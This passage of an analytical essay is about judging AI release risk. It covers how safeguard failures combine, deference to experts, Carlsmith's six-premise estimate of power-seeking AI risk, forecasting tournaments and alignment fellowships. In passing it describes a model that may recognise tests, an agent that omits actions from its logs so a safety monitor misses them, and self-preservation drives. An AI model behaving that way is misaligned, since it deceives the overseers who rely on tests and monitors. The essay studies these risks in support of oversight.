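Safeguards need a different rule. If any one of three safeguards is enough to prevent the harm, the chance that all of them fail can't exceed the failure rate of the best one. In the earlier example, this gives a bound of 10%. The true figure was 5% with the shared cause and 0.1% without it, so the bound holds in both cases but may be far too pessimistic. A company that used it might withhold a safe model. Lewis and colleagues also warned that bounds are useful only if they are not too wide.

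Dividing the problem is enough for a release decision if all of these conditions hold:

- The specialists are assessing the same version of the system in the same use, and they mean the same things by the terms they share.
- Their list of dangers leaves out nothing large, or some physical limit keeps the damage small whatever goes wrong.
- The parts affect each other only through known channels, and somebody has tested them together.
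- The calculation includes the shared causes, or it uses bounds that hold however closely the failures are connected.
- The answer is clearly above or below a level of risk that the company has already decided to accept.

A model that only sorts a shop's emails into folders, with no internet access and no ability to send or delete anything, might meet all five. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had difficulty meeting them. Its users would have given it tasks too varied to list, and it might have recognised tests, as its predecessor seemed to. There would also have been little time to collect data, because OpenAI had planned to launch it within two months of publishing its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. By comparison, the Lewis committee thought that roughly 300 reactor-years of commercial experience were too few to measure reactor risk directly.

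Somebody also has to check whether the conditions hold, which takes knowledge of several fields. For a stable design like air traffic control, one thorough check may be enough for years. A developer that keeps changing its models and the tools they can use would have to repeat much of that check at each release.

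## How one person can judge a risk that spans several fields

Nobody can learn machine learning, security, economics and philosophy well enough to repeat the specialists' work in all four, so anyone judging the overall risk has to rely on findings they can't check, from people whose competence they may not be able to assess.

### Relying on findings one cannot check

Specialists already depend on each other like this, even within one subject. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. They spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if the results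 required it.

Hardwig concludes that people can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think someone else does. Where experts exist, a layperson should normally defer to them. The layperson may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good. The main exception is when the expert shows signs of bias or dishonesty. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects the claim that their testimony provides no evidence. On either view, an official deciding on a release has to trust the specialists.

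Hardwig also describes how such knowledge fits together. In a simplified version, B knows one fact and C knows another. D learns both facts from them and contributes only the knowledge that together they imply a third. D has no first-hand evidence for either of the first two facts.

D acts as an integrator. Suppose B reports that a monitor catches 95% of the unsafe actions in an AI agent's log, and C reports that the agent sometimes leaves actions out of the log. D concludes that the monitor gives less protection than its score suggests. D can defer to B and C for the two reports, but can't defer to anyone on how they connect unless somebody is already an expert on that connection. Hardwig accepts that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must suspend belief or settle the matter on some nonrational basis. But a company that suspends belief about a model must still decide whether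 to release it.

### Telling good experts from bad ones

D also has to pick the right B and C. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains how outsiders can sometimes identify experts. Some fields produce results that anyone can judge, so people who know no aeronautics can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Other fields can be checked through a related field. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field with neither kind of check a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise the other experts. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics.

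Outsiders seem able to check only some of the claims made in alignment research. For example, an outsider can test a claim about a monitor by having somebody plant 100 unsafe actions in an agent's logs and counting how many the monitor flags. There is no comparable test for claims about how a superintelligence would behave, or about how much risk it is acceptable for a company to impose on strangers.

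In what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognize expertise, a complete novice can't tell who the experts are, but someone with partial expertise has some evidence to go on. In Nguyen's example, an adviser keeps raising new arguments that turn out, on reflection, to be better than that person's own. This is a reason to think the adviser knows more, even if the person could never have come up with the arguments.

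People use their own judgment to choose their advisers, so if that judgment is badly wrong, they will choose advisers who make it worse. Nguyen argues that this can happen without any laziness or bad faith. An official who already believes in Basinland, the more hopeful of Lau and Irving's two pictures of alignment, may think the researchers who share that view are the most perceptive and take their agreement as confirmation. Listening to everybody equally does not reliably solve this. In computer simulations that Nguyen cites, it helped only if confident people tended to be right.

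### How findings go wrong outside their field

The philosopher Elijah Millgram is more pessimistic, arguing in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that extreme specialization leaves experts unable to assess each other's work because they have different standards for a good argument. In *Are you Serious?*, Millgram (2018) observes that an argument philosophers find elegant can seem fragile to historians, and that philosophers can see a case historians find decisive as piles of evidence.

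Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, replies more hopefully that we should expect experts to explain themselves to each other and to the public. Millgram doubts that explanations are enough. Bright students can keep finding objections to a philosophical argument for as long as the teacher lets them, but knowing which objections are serious takes long experience.

Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, thinks another of Millgram's problems is the most threatening. Every argument has defeaters, or conditions under which it stops working, and people outside the field often don't know them. Someone whose stiff shoulders improve after an exercise from a physical therapist may teach it to friends without knowing that it won't help after a car accident and can make one kind of nerve problem worse. The Reactor Safety Study made this kind of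 mistake when it applied a formula for random failures to the valves at Browns Ferry.

Nguyen's remedy is to pass less between fields. For example, a laboratory with a new blood test could run the test itself, tell clients exactly how to collect the blood, and send back one number with a list of things that might have gone wrong. This would be safer than teaching every hospital and zoologist how the test works. Training people in both fields also works, but it can take years. A monitoring team could follow the laboratory's example and report that its monitor catches 95% of unsafe file deletions, provided the agent logs every command. The integrator would not need to know how the monitor works, but would need to ask somebody else whether the agent logs every command.

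This protects the integrator only from defeaters that the specialists thought to list. The monitoring team, for example, may not know that another team has trained the agent to write shorter reports. Millgram suggests looking for such problems by examining how a field's results fare in all the other fields that use them. If several of those fields run into trouble, the fault may lie in something they all rely on. An integrator could do the same after several surprises from one AI model, for example by checking whether the teams all used the same test data.

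### Learning to speak the language

Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, points out that scientists who need each other's results often develop a simplified shared language, and that general tools such as game theory already carry ideas between fields. An integrator might therefore make a lot of progress by learning to talk with specialists.

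The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise. People with interactional expertise can discuss a field's work fluently with its practitioners, though they couldn't do the work themselves. People acquire expertise by spending time among experts, according to *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016). Collins did this with physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by violent cosmic events. The contact began in 1972, as part of a doctorate in sociology (Collins, 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*).

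Collins and Evans tested for interactional expertise by having an expert question another expert and a pretender, then try to tell them apart. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* likens this to a Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In the mid-2000s, Collins and a gravitational wave physicist each answered a set of technical questions, and nine specialists in the field read the answers. Seven couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

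One sociologist's success might only show that the sociologist was unusually clever. The trials with colour-blind people are more persuasive because they included a comparison. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, were good at passing as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who have seldom heard anyone describe having it, were much worse at pretending to have it. This suggests that the colour-blind people succeeded because of their long exposure to the language.

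These tests show that someone can learn to talk like a specialist without doing a specialist's work, but not that the person can tell which side of a live dispute is right. Collins quotes a report that the physicist Alan Sokal was struck by the sociologist's grasp of physics but thought it would not be enough for more ambitious research on science. The role of practice is also in dispute. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) answer Ribeiro and Lima's critique of the whole idea.

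Time is a bigger obstacle for integrators. Collins had been in contact with one field for more than thirty years before passing the test, and nobody can study each of four fields for that long. But an integrator doesn't have to pass as a practitioner. It may be enough to understand the conditions under which a finding holds, notice when a specialist's answer doesn't address the question, and know whom to ask next. A better test would give candidates several expert reports with a hidden conflict and measure whether they find it and question the right specialist about it.

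### Integration and trespassing

Fluency can also make people overconfident. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when people who are competent in one field pass judgment in another where they are not. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for illnesses including cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients, but Pauling disputed the results.

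Ballantyne recognises that many questions belong to several fields at once. Whether to release an AI model is one of them, so any specialist who answers it alone is likely to trespass on other fields. But if every judgment outside one's training counted as trespassing, nobody could legitimately judge the overall risk.

One way to tell integration from trespassing is to look at where people rely on their own authority. On a question inside an established field, they should report what its specialists believe, including any disagreements and conditions. If they reject the specialists' view, they should give their reasons and let the specialists answer. They can rely on their own reasoning about how findings from different fields combine, but specialists in those fields should be able to check it.

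An economist is trespassing if they argue that a model must be honest because its developer would otherwise lose money. They are replacing evidence about the model with a guess based on incentives. The economist would be integrating if they took the measured rate of unreported actions from a machine learning researcher, worked out what it would mean across ten million users, and asked the researcher whether the rate was likely to hold for those users. Pauling was trespassing because whether vitamin C treats cancer is a medical question, and he rejected the medical evidence.

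The test shouldn't rule out every outsider who disagrees with a field, because some mistakes are visible without specialist training. For example, a reader didn't need to have run a reactor to see that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the control rods was arbitrary.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021, is the best-known attempt by one person to judge the overall risk from advanced AI. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher and was then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming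 the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Main fields involved | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and persuasion | Machine learning | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | Economics | 80% | 52% |
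| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | Machine learning | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in these ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Security, economics | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future | Security, politics | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Philosophy | 95% | 5.1% |

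The total was about 5%. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, alignment researchers and others for reviews. Their overall estimates ranged from a small fraction of 1% to more than 70%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low.

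Dividing the question made it easier to see where informed people differed, since two people who disagree about the total can compare their answers premise by premise, but it did not bring them close to agreement. Carlsmith also does well on the test for trespassing. Most of the premises are outside philosophy, but Carlsmith stated each one separately, exposed it to criticism from people who knew more about it, and replied to them in public, though none of this shows that 5% or 10% is right.

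### What can go wrong with the multiplication

The premises depend on each other, and the multiplication accounts for this because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. But Carlsmith acknowledges that people may find it hard to properly imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

The error can be large. Suppose that Basinland and the more dangerous Adversaria are equally likely. In Adversaria, the third, fourth and fifth premises each have a 90% chance of being true. In Basinland, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each premise has a 50% chance of being true, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the third premise is true, we are probably in Adversaria, which raises the chance of the fourth to 82%. If the third and fourth are both true, the chance of the fifth is 89%. The probability that all three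 are true is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Because the premises depend on one another, anyone who later revises one estimate has to check whether other estimates should change too. Suppose a reader thinks that AI's rapid progress since 2021 has raised the chance of the first premise to 95%. If nothing else changes, the overall risk rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. But faster progress might also leave less time to make the systems safe or to prepare defences. If the third and fifth premises each rise to 50% as a result, the overall risk is 11.7%.

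The number of premises can also distort the answer. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. Someone who never goes above 90% can't reach more than 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten. Carlsmith also says that using very few premises has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things must all happen. The number of premises is partly the writer's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches Carlsmith's premises to a different set of claims, including a separate one about whether AI systems will know that they are in training.

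Soares's comments raised a related concern, that listing the different ways things could go wrong might be more natural than listing the steps that must all occur for things to go wrong. One could also ask what has to go right. If a good outcome also needs six things, and the same cautious person gives each at most 90%, the chance of a good outcome is at most 53% and the risk is at least 47%. The same caution can therefore make the risk look small or large, depending on which outcome the person divides into steps. Estimating the risk both ways would at least reveal the problem.

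The six premises also leave out some routes to disaster. For instance, a careless company might release a dangerous system even if safe ones were fairly easy to build. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post announcing the report, objected that Carlsmith had treated the risk from scenarios meeting all six premises as roughly the whole risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI. Carlsmith accepts in the report that an estimate based on the six premises is only a lower bound on that risk. Misuse of AI by people would be a further risk.

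### Signs of good judgment

People who judge overall risk well should be able to explain how the findings depend on each other. If OpenAI had asked someone to assess GPT-6.1 Astra, a good assessor would have explained which safeguards relied on the model being honest about its own actions, and how the verdict would change if the model were less honest than it appeared in tests. They would also have separated what they had checked from what they had taken on trust, and named the people they had trusted.

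A good assessor also says in advance what would change their verdict, in terms specific enough for others to check, such as "I would oppose release if the monitor missed more than five of 100 planted actions." A statement like "More testing would be useful" is too vague. If the test goes badly, others can then see whether the assessor changes the verdict or finds a reason to ignore the result.

Specialists should also recognise their own findings in the assessor's summary, including the conditions under which those findings stop holding. The summary should include the best argument from an expert who disagrees with the verdict, in terms that the expert would accept. An assessor who consulted only like-minded people would find this difficult. When an assessor gives a number, readers can ask whether the assessor tried dividing the problem another way and, if the answers differed, why the assessor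 preferred one of them.

These signs are better for ruling out poor assessors than for identifying good ones, because a careful writer could learn to produce all of them and still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

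## Whether generalists or specialists forecast AI better

If a careful assessor can still be wrong by a factor of ten, the obvious check is to compare predictions with what happened. Organisers of forecasting tournaments do this by asking many people for probabilities on the same questions and scoring everyone by the same rule once the answers are known. Forecasters often have to weigh evidence from several fields, so their scores are the closest available measure of broad judgment.

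A common scoring rule is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 80% scores 0.04 and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49.

Forecasting is a narrower task than judging overall risk. The organisers choose the questions, so a forecaster never has to notice that an important one is missing. Most questions are about whether something will happen, while an official considering a release needs to know what would follow from each option. A forecaster can also score well without being able to explain how the evidence fits together.

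### Foxes and hedgehogs

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would come next. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. He spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

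Tetlock typically asked the experts whether some quantity, such as a country's defence spending, would stay about the same, rise or fall. They gave a probability for each outcome, for regions both inside and outside their specialty. Tetlock scored more than 80,000 of these forecasts and compared them with crude rules, such as giving all three outcomes equal chances or assuming that recent change would continue. On average, the experts did little better than equal guessing and worse than simple extrapolation.

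Some experts forecast better than others, and the difference lay mostly in how they thought. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things through one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas, tolerate loose ends and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and an expert's political leaning, left or right, made little difference.

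Experts forecast clearly better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, but specialists in a region did no better than well-read experts from other areas. Hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, did especially badly on long-range questions about their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend that idea.

The study is weaker evidence for generalists over specialists than it is often taken to be. Foxes are defined by their style of thinking, so even a cryptographer who has never published outside cryptography could be one. The well-read outsiders in the study were also political and economic experts, so they were forecasting in areas close to their own. Big Think points out that findings about geopolitical forecasts may not apply to biology or AI, where an outsider may not understand the question.

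Tetlock and colleagues later entered a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, and called roughly the top 2% of their volunteers *superforecasters*. These are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, a research group that Tetlock co-founded ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared how superforecasters and specialists forecast the largest risks. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up their arguments and revised their numbers.

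The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they were right. The tournament offered prizes for good written arguments as well.

Hadshar's summary, written with the organisers, gives the median forecasts for AI. An AI catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000.

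| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about other risks, but they disagreed most about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

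Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts was about what powerful AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold.

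Four months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence patiently, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where they couldn't be proved embarrassingly wrong for decades. The format may also have contributed. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime, and another wished there had been live calls to examine the assumptions.

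The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' medians therefore reflect only specialists who were willing to spend months on the tournament, and other specialists might have given quite different numbers.

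Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, seemed to favour the superforecasters. Within both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower risk estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. Their higher scores are therefore weak evidence that they are better at judging risks as far ahead as 2100.

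### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred. Three of the four questions on this progress concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and the fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

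| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised on every question. The four outcomes were not independent, because all of them resulted from language models improving faster than people expected. The evidence is therefore closer to a single question on which the experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would treat the outcomes as independent and overstate the experts' advantage, suggesting that their forecasts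 fitted events about 65 times better.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Specialists in both fields expected more change than generalists did, but that change happened only in AI. The AI experts' better results may therefore be due partly to specialists' general optimism about their own subjects, as well as to what they knew.

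Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that simply extended the current trend, much as Tetlock's experts had failed two decades earlier.

### Does fast AI progress count against generalists?

Later forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

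Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasts about mathematics were further off, and specialists were as wrong as generalists. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, which has seven famous problems with a $1 million reward each. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

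Company leaders' forecasts held up during eighteen months of unusually fast progress, but this doesn't show that they are the best judges, because constant optimism could have produced the same record. They could also see unreleased models, and they profit when investors expect rapid progress. They would probably have made similar promises if progress had been slow, and then their record would look terrible.

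The superforecasters' errors might come from the opposite tendency, which is to doubt dramatic predictions. On most subjects, someone who hears a dramatic prediction should ask how often such predictions come true and lower their estimate to match. This habit worked well for superforecasters on hydrogen. It also worked well for most of Todd's forecasters on the wider economy, where they rightly expected no large effects on output or employment yet, but it made estimates of AI's abilities too low.

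Forecasting from past rates of change can still be useful, because the result depends on which past period the forecaster uses. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. Todd's forecasts often landed about halfway between the two trends.

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubled every year until 2024 and every six months after that. Over the next two years, the old trend would multiply it by 4 (two doublings) and the new one by 16 (four doublings). A forecaster who took the midpoint, three doublings, would predict 8 and be wrong by a factor of two. Todd also admits misreading the scale. On the relevant curve, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so the low early scores hid a lot of progress.

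Arithmetic alone can't tell a forecaster which trend to extend. It helps to know why progress sped up, and whether the methods responsible still have room to improve. This is subject knowledge, though of a kind that a diligent outsider can pick up in months. Todd, a writer on AI rather than an AI researcher, had argued in March 2025 that the four main drivers of progress would all continue, and made formal forecasts that were usually closer than the experts' medians. (Todd was also the one keeping score, and only five of those forecasts were far enough along to judge.)

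For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, nine months after first asking the question. Superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, which left the two groups close together. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050. Both groups were still too cautious about the near future. They expected the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed in May, a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

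Superforecasters are the specialists on one AI question, which is when AI will match top human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median answer as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI had probably reached parity by July 2026. Superforecasters lagged on mathematics and revenue but came closest on the subject they knew best, though their estimate was still too late. This suggests that they did worse on the other questions because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

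A few misses are still hard to explain that way. In the summer of 2026, when the recent pace of progress was already plain, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in every other field seem to fail there.

This evidence counts somewhat against generalists, who relied on a habit that works on most subjects and were slow to recognise that AI was an exception. It counts less against breadth itself, because the narrower experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

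### What the specialists were missing

Knowing AI well helps more with forecasting its abilities than with forecasting its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly early in careers related to AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also close on most other benchmarks, but progress on one for hacking skills was faster than they predicted.

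Their forecasts of the consequences were much worse. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Many reasoned correctly that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, but didn't expect them to give novices useful help with known ones. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. These questions depend on business customers, biology and public opinion, and a machine learning specialist may know no more about those than anyone else.

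This was one survey of volunteers, and benchmark data are easier to extrapolate than public opinion data. But its result matches the division of labour in a release decision, where a correct forecast of what a model can do is only one input.

Specialists may also not know the basic ideas of a neighbouring branch. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, about how well they knew certain concepts. "Unfamiliar" in this table means that they had never heard of the concept or had only heard of it.

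| Concept | What it means | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of very different goals to call for the same steps, such as avoiding shutdown | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
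| Markov random fields | A way of representing how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% |

The last two rows are topics from ordinary machine learning. If two in five AI experts don't know a textbook topic in their own field, it is less surprising that some don't know a term from the safety literature. Safety researchers, for their part, knew less than the other experts about the harder machine learning concepts.

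People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data can't show whether this is right, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. When Field gave participants short readings on AI risk, their views hardly shifted.

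People can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what the term describes. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and only about a tenth of the sample worked on safety, so none of these percentages is strong evidence alone. They do show that a company can't assume that an excellent machine learning researcher has considered the main arguments about losing control of AI, or that a safety researcher could check the statistics behind a test.

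### Which combination did best

People close to the subject forecast AI's technical progress better than generalists who were new to it. Their advantage shrank or disappeared when they forecast consequences outside the laboratory. The best judge of both would probably be someone with a fox's habits of mind who has followed AI closely enough to know which trends matter, and who asks others about biology or markets. This is an inference from separate results, because nobody has run a tournament comparing such people with the other two types.

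Combining several people's forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Each participant had already weighed the evidence on the whole question, so the median pooled overall judgments rather than adding up separate findings about security and economics. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that a company could replace an integrator with a fixed formula. The median also could not remove an error that nearly everyone shared, such as expecting AI to improve slowly.

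Expert panels that write reports pool judgments too, though they usually have to agree on words instead of averaging numbers.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, and the most accurate quarter were about as worried as the rest. These results give little support to the idea that a company could use people's records on short-term questions to decide whom to trust about catastrophic risk.

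Near-term results don't favour either camp, partly because both expected similar things in the short run. Karger and colleagues found that people who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years.

The scoring rule is another reason. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, this error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's Brier score. Saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. A forecaster could therefore understate every catastrophic risk tenfold and still finish near the top of a tournament.

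Waiting until 2030 won't help much either in judging which group forecasts better. The AI experts gave a 0.02% chance of extinction from AI by then, and the superforecasters 0.0001%. If humanity is still here in 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of about 1.0002 to 1.

People may not mean much by such small numbers. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's researchers was surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom had thought about the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. It is unclear how much smaller the effect would be, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians for 2100.

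In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. To find evidence that might bring the two sides together, they searched jointly for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust someone's view of what the next model will be able to do, but only a slight reason to trust their view of whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

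## Training, hiring and rewarding people with breadth

Someone who follows AI closely, draws on many ideas rather than one big theory, and knows whom to ask about security or economics would probably be a good judge of overall risk. Few programmes in alignment research aim to train such people. Most teach newcomers to do good research in one branch, which is also what most employers in the field want.

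### How newcomers enter the field

Many newcomers start with a fellowship, usually a few months of research under an experienced mentor. One fellowship, MATS, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* When MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme, it had 527 alumni, and 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security.

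Applicants to AI safety fellowships choose from lists of mentors' projects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg compares these projects to bets, since they show which lines of research people in the field expect to matter. Until the summer of 2026, MATS also reviewed applications separately for each research stream. A fellow therefore tends to enter the field through one mentor's line of work.

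In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts to find out what employers wanted. They explain that MATS relies heavily on finding talent because its research phase lasted only ten weeks and the skills take years to learn. They say choosing applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" works better than training even a fast learner from scratch.

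MATS has tried to teach fellows about the wider field, with limited success. Fellows who had to attend seminars rated them lower than later fellows who could choose whether to attend, but attendance at the optional seminars fell as fellows spent more time on their projects. The ratings came from different cohorts, so the attendance requirement may not explain the whole difference.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

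The 2024 study sorts researchers into three types, though few people fit only one.

| Type | What they do well | Demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next | High almost everywhere |
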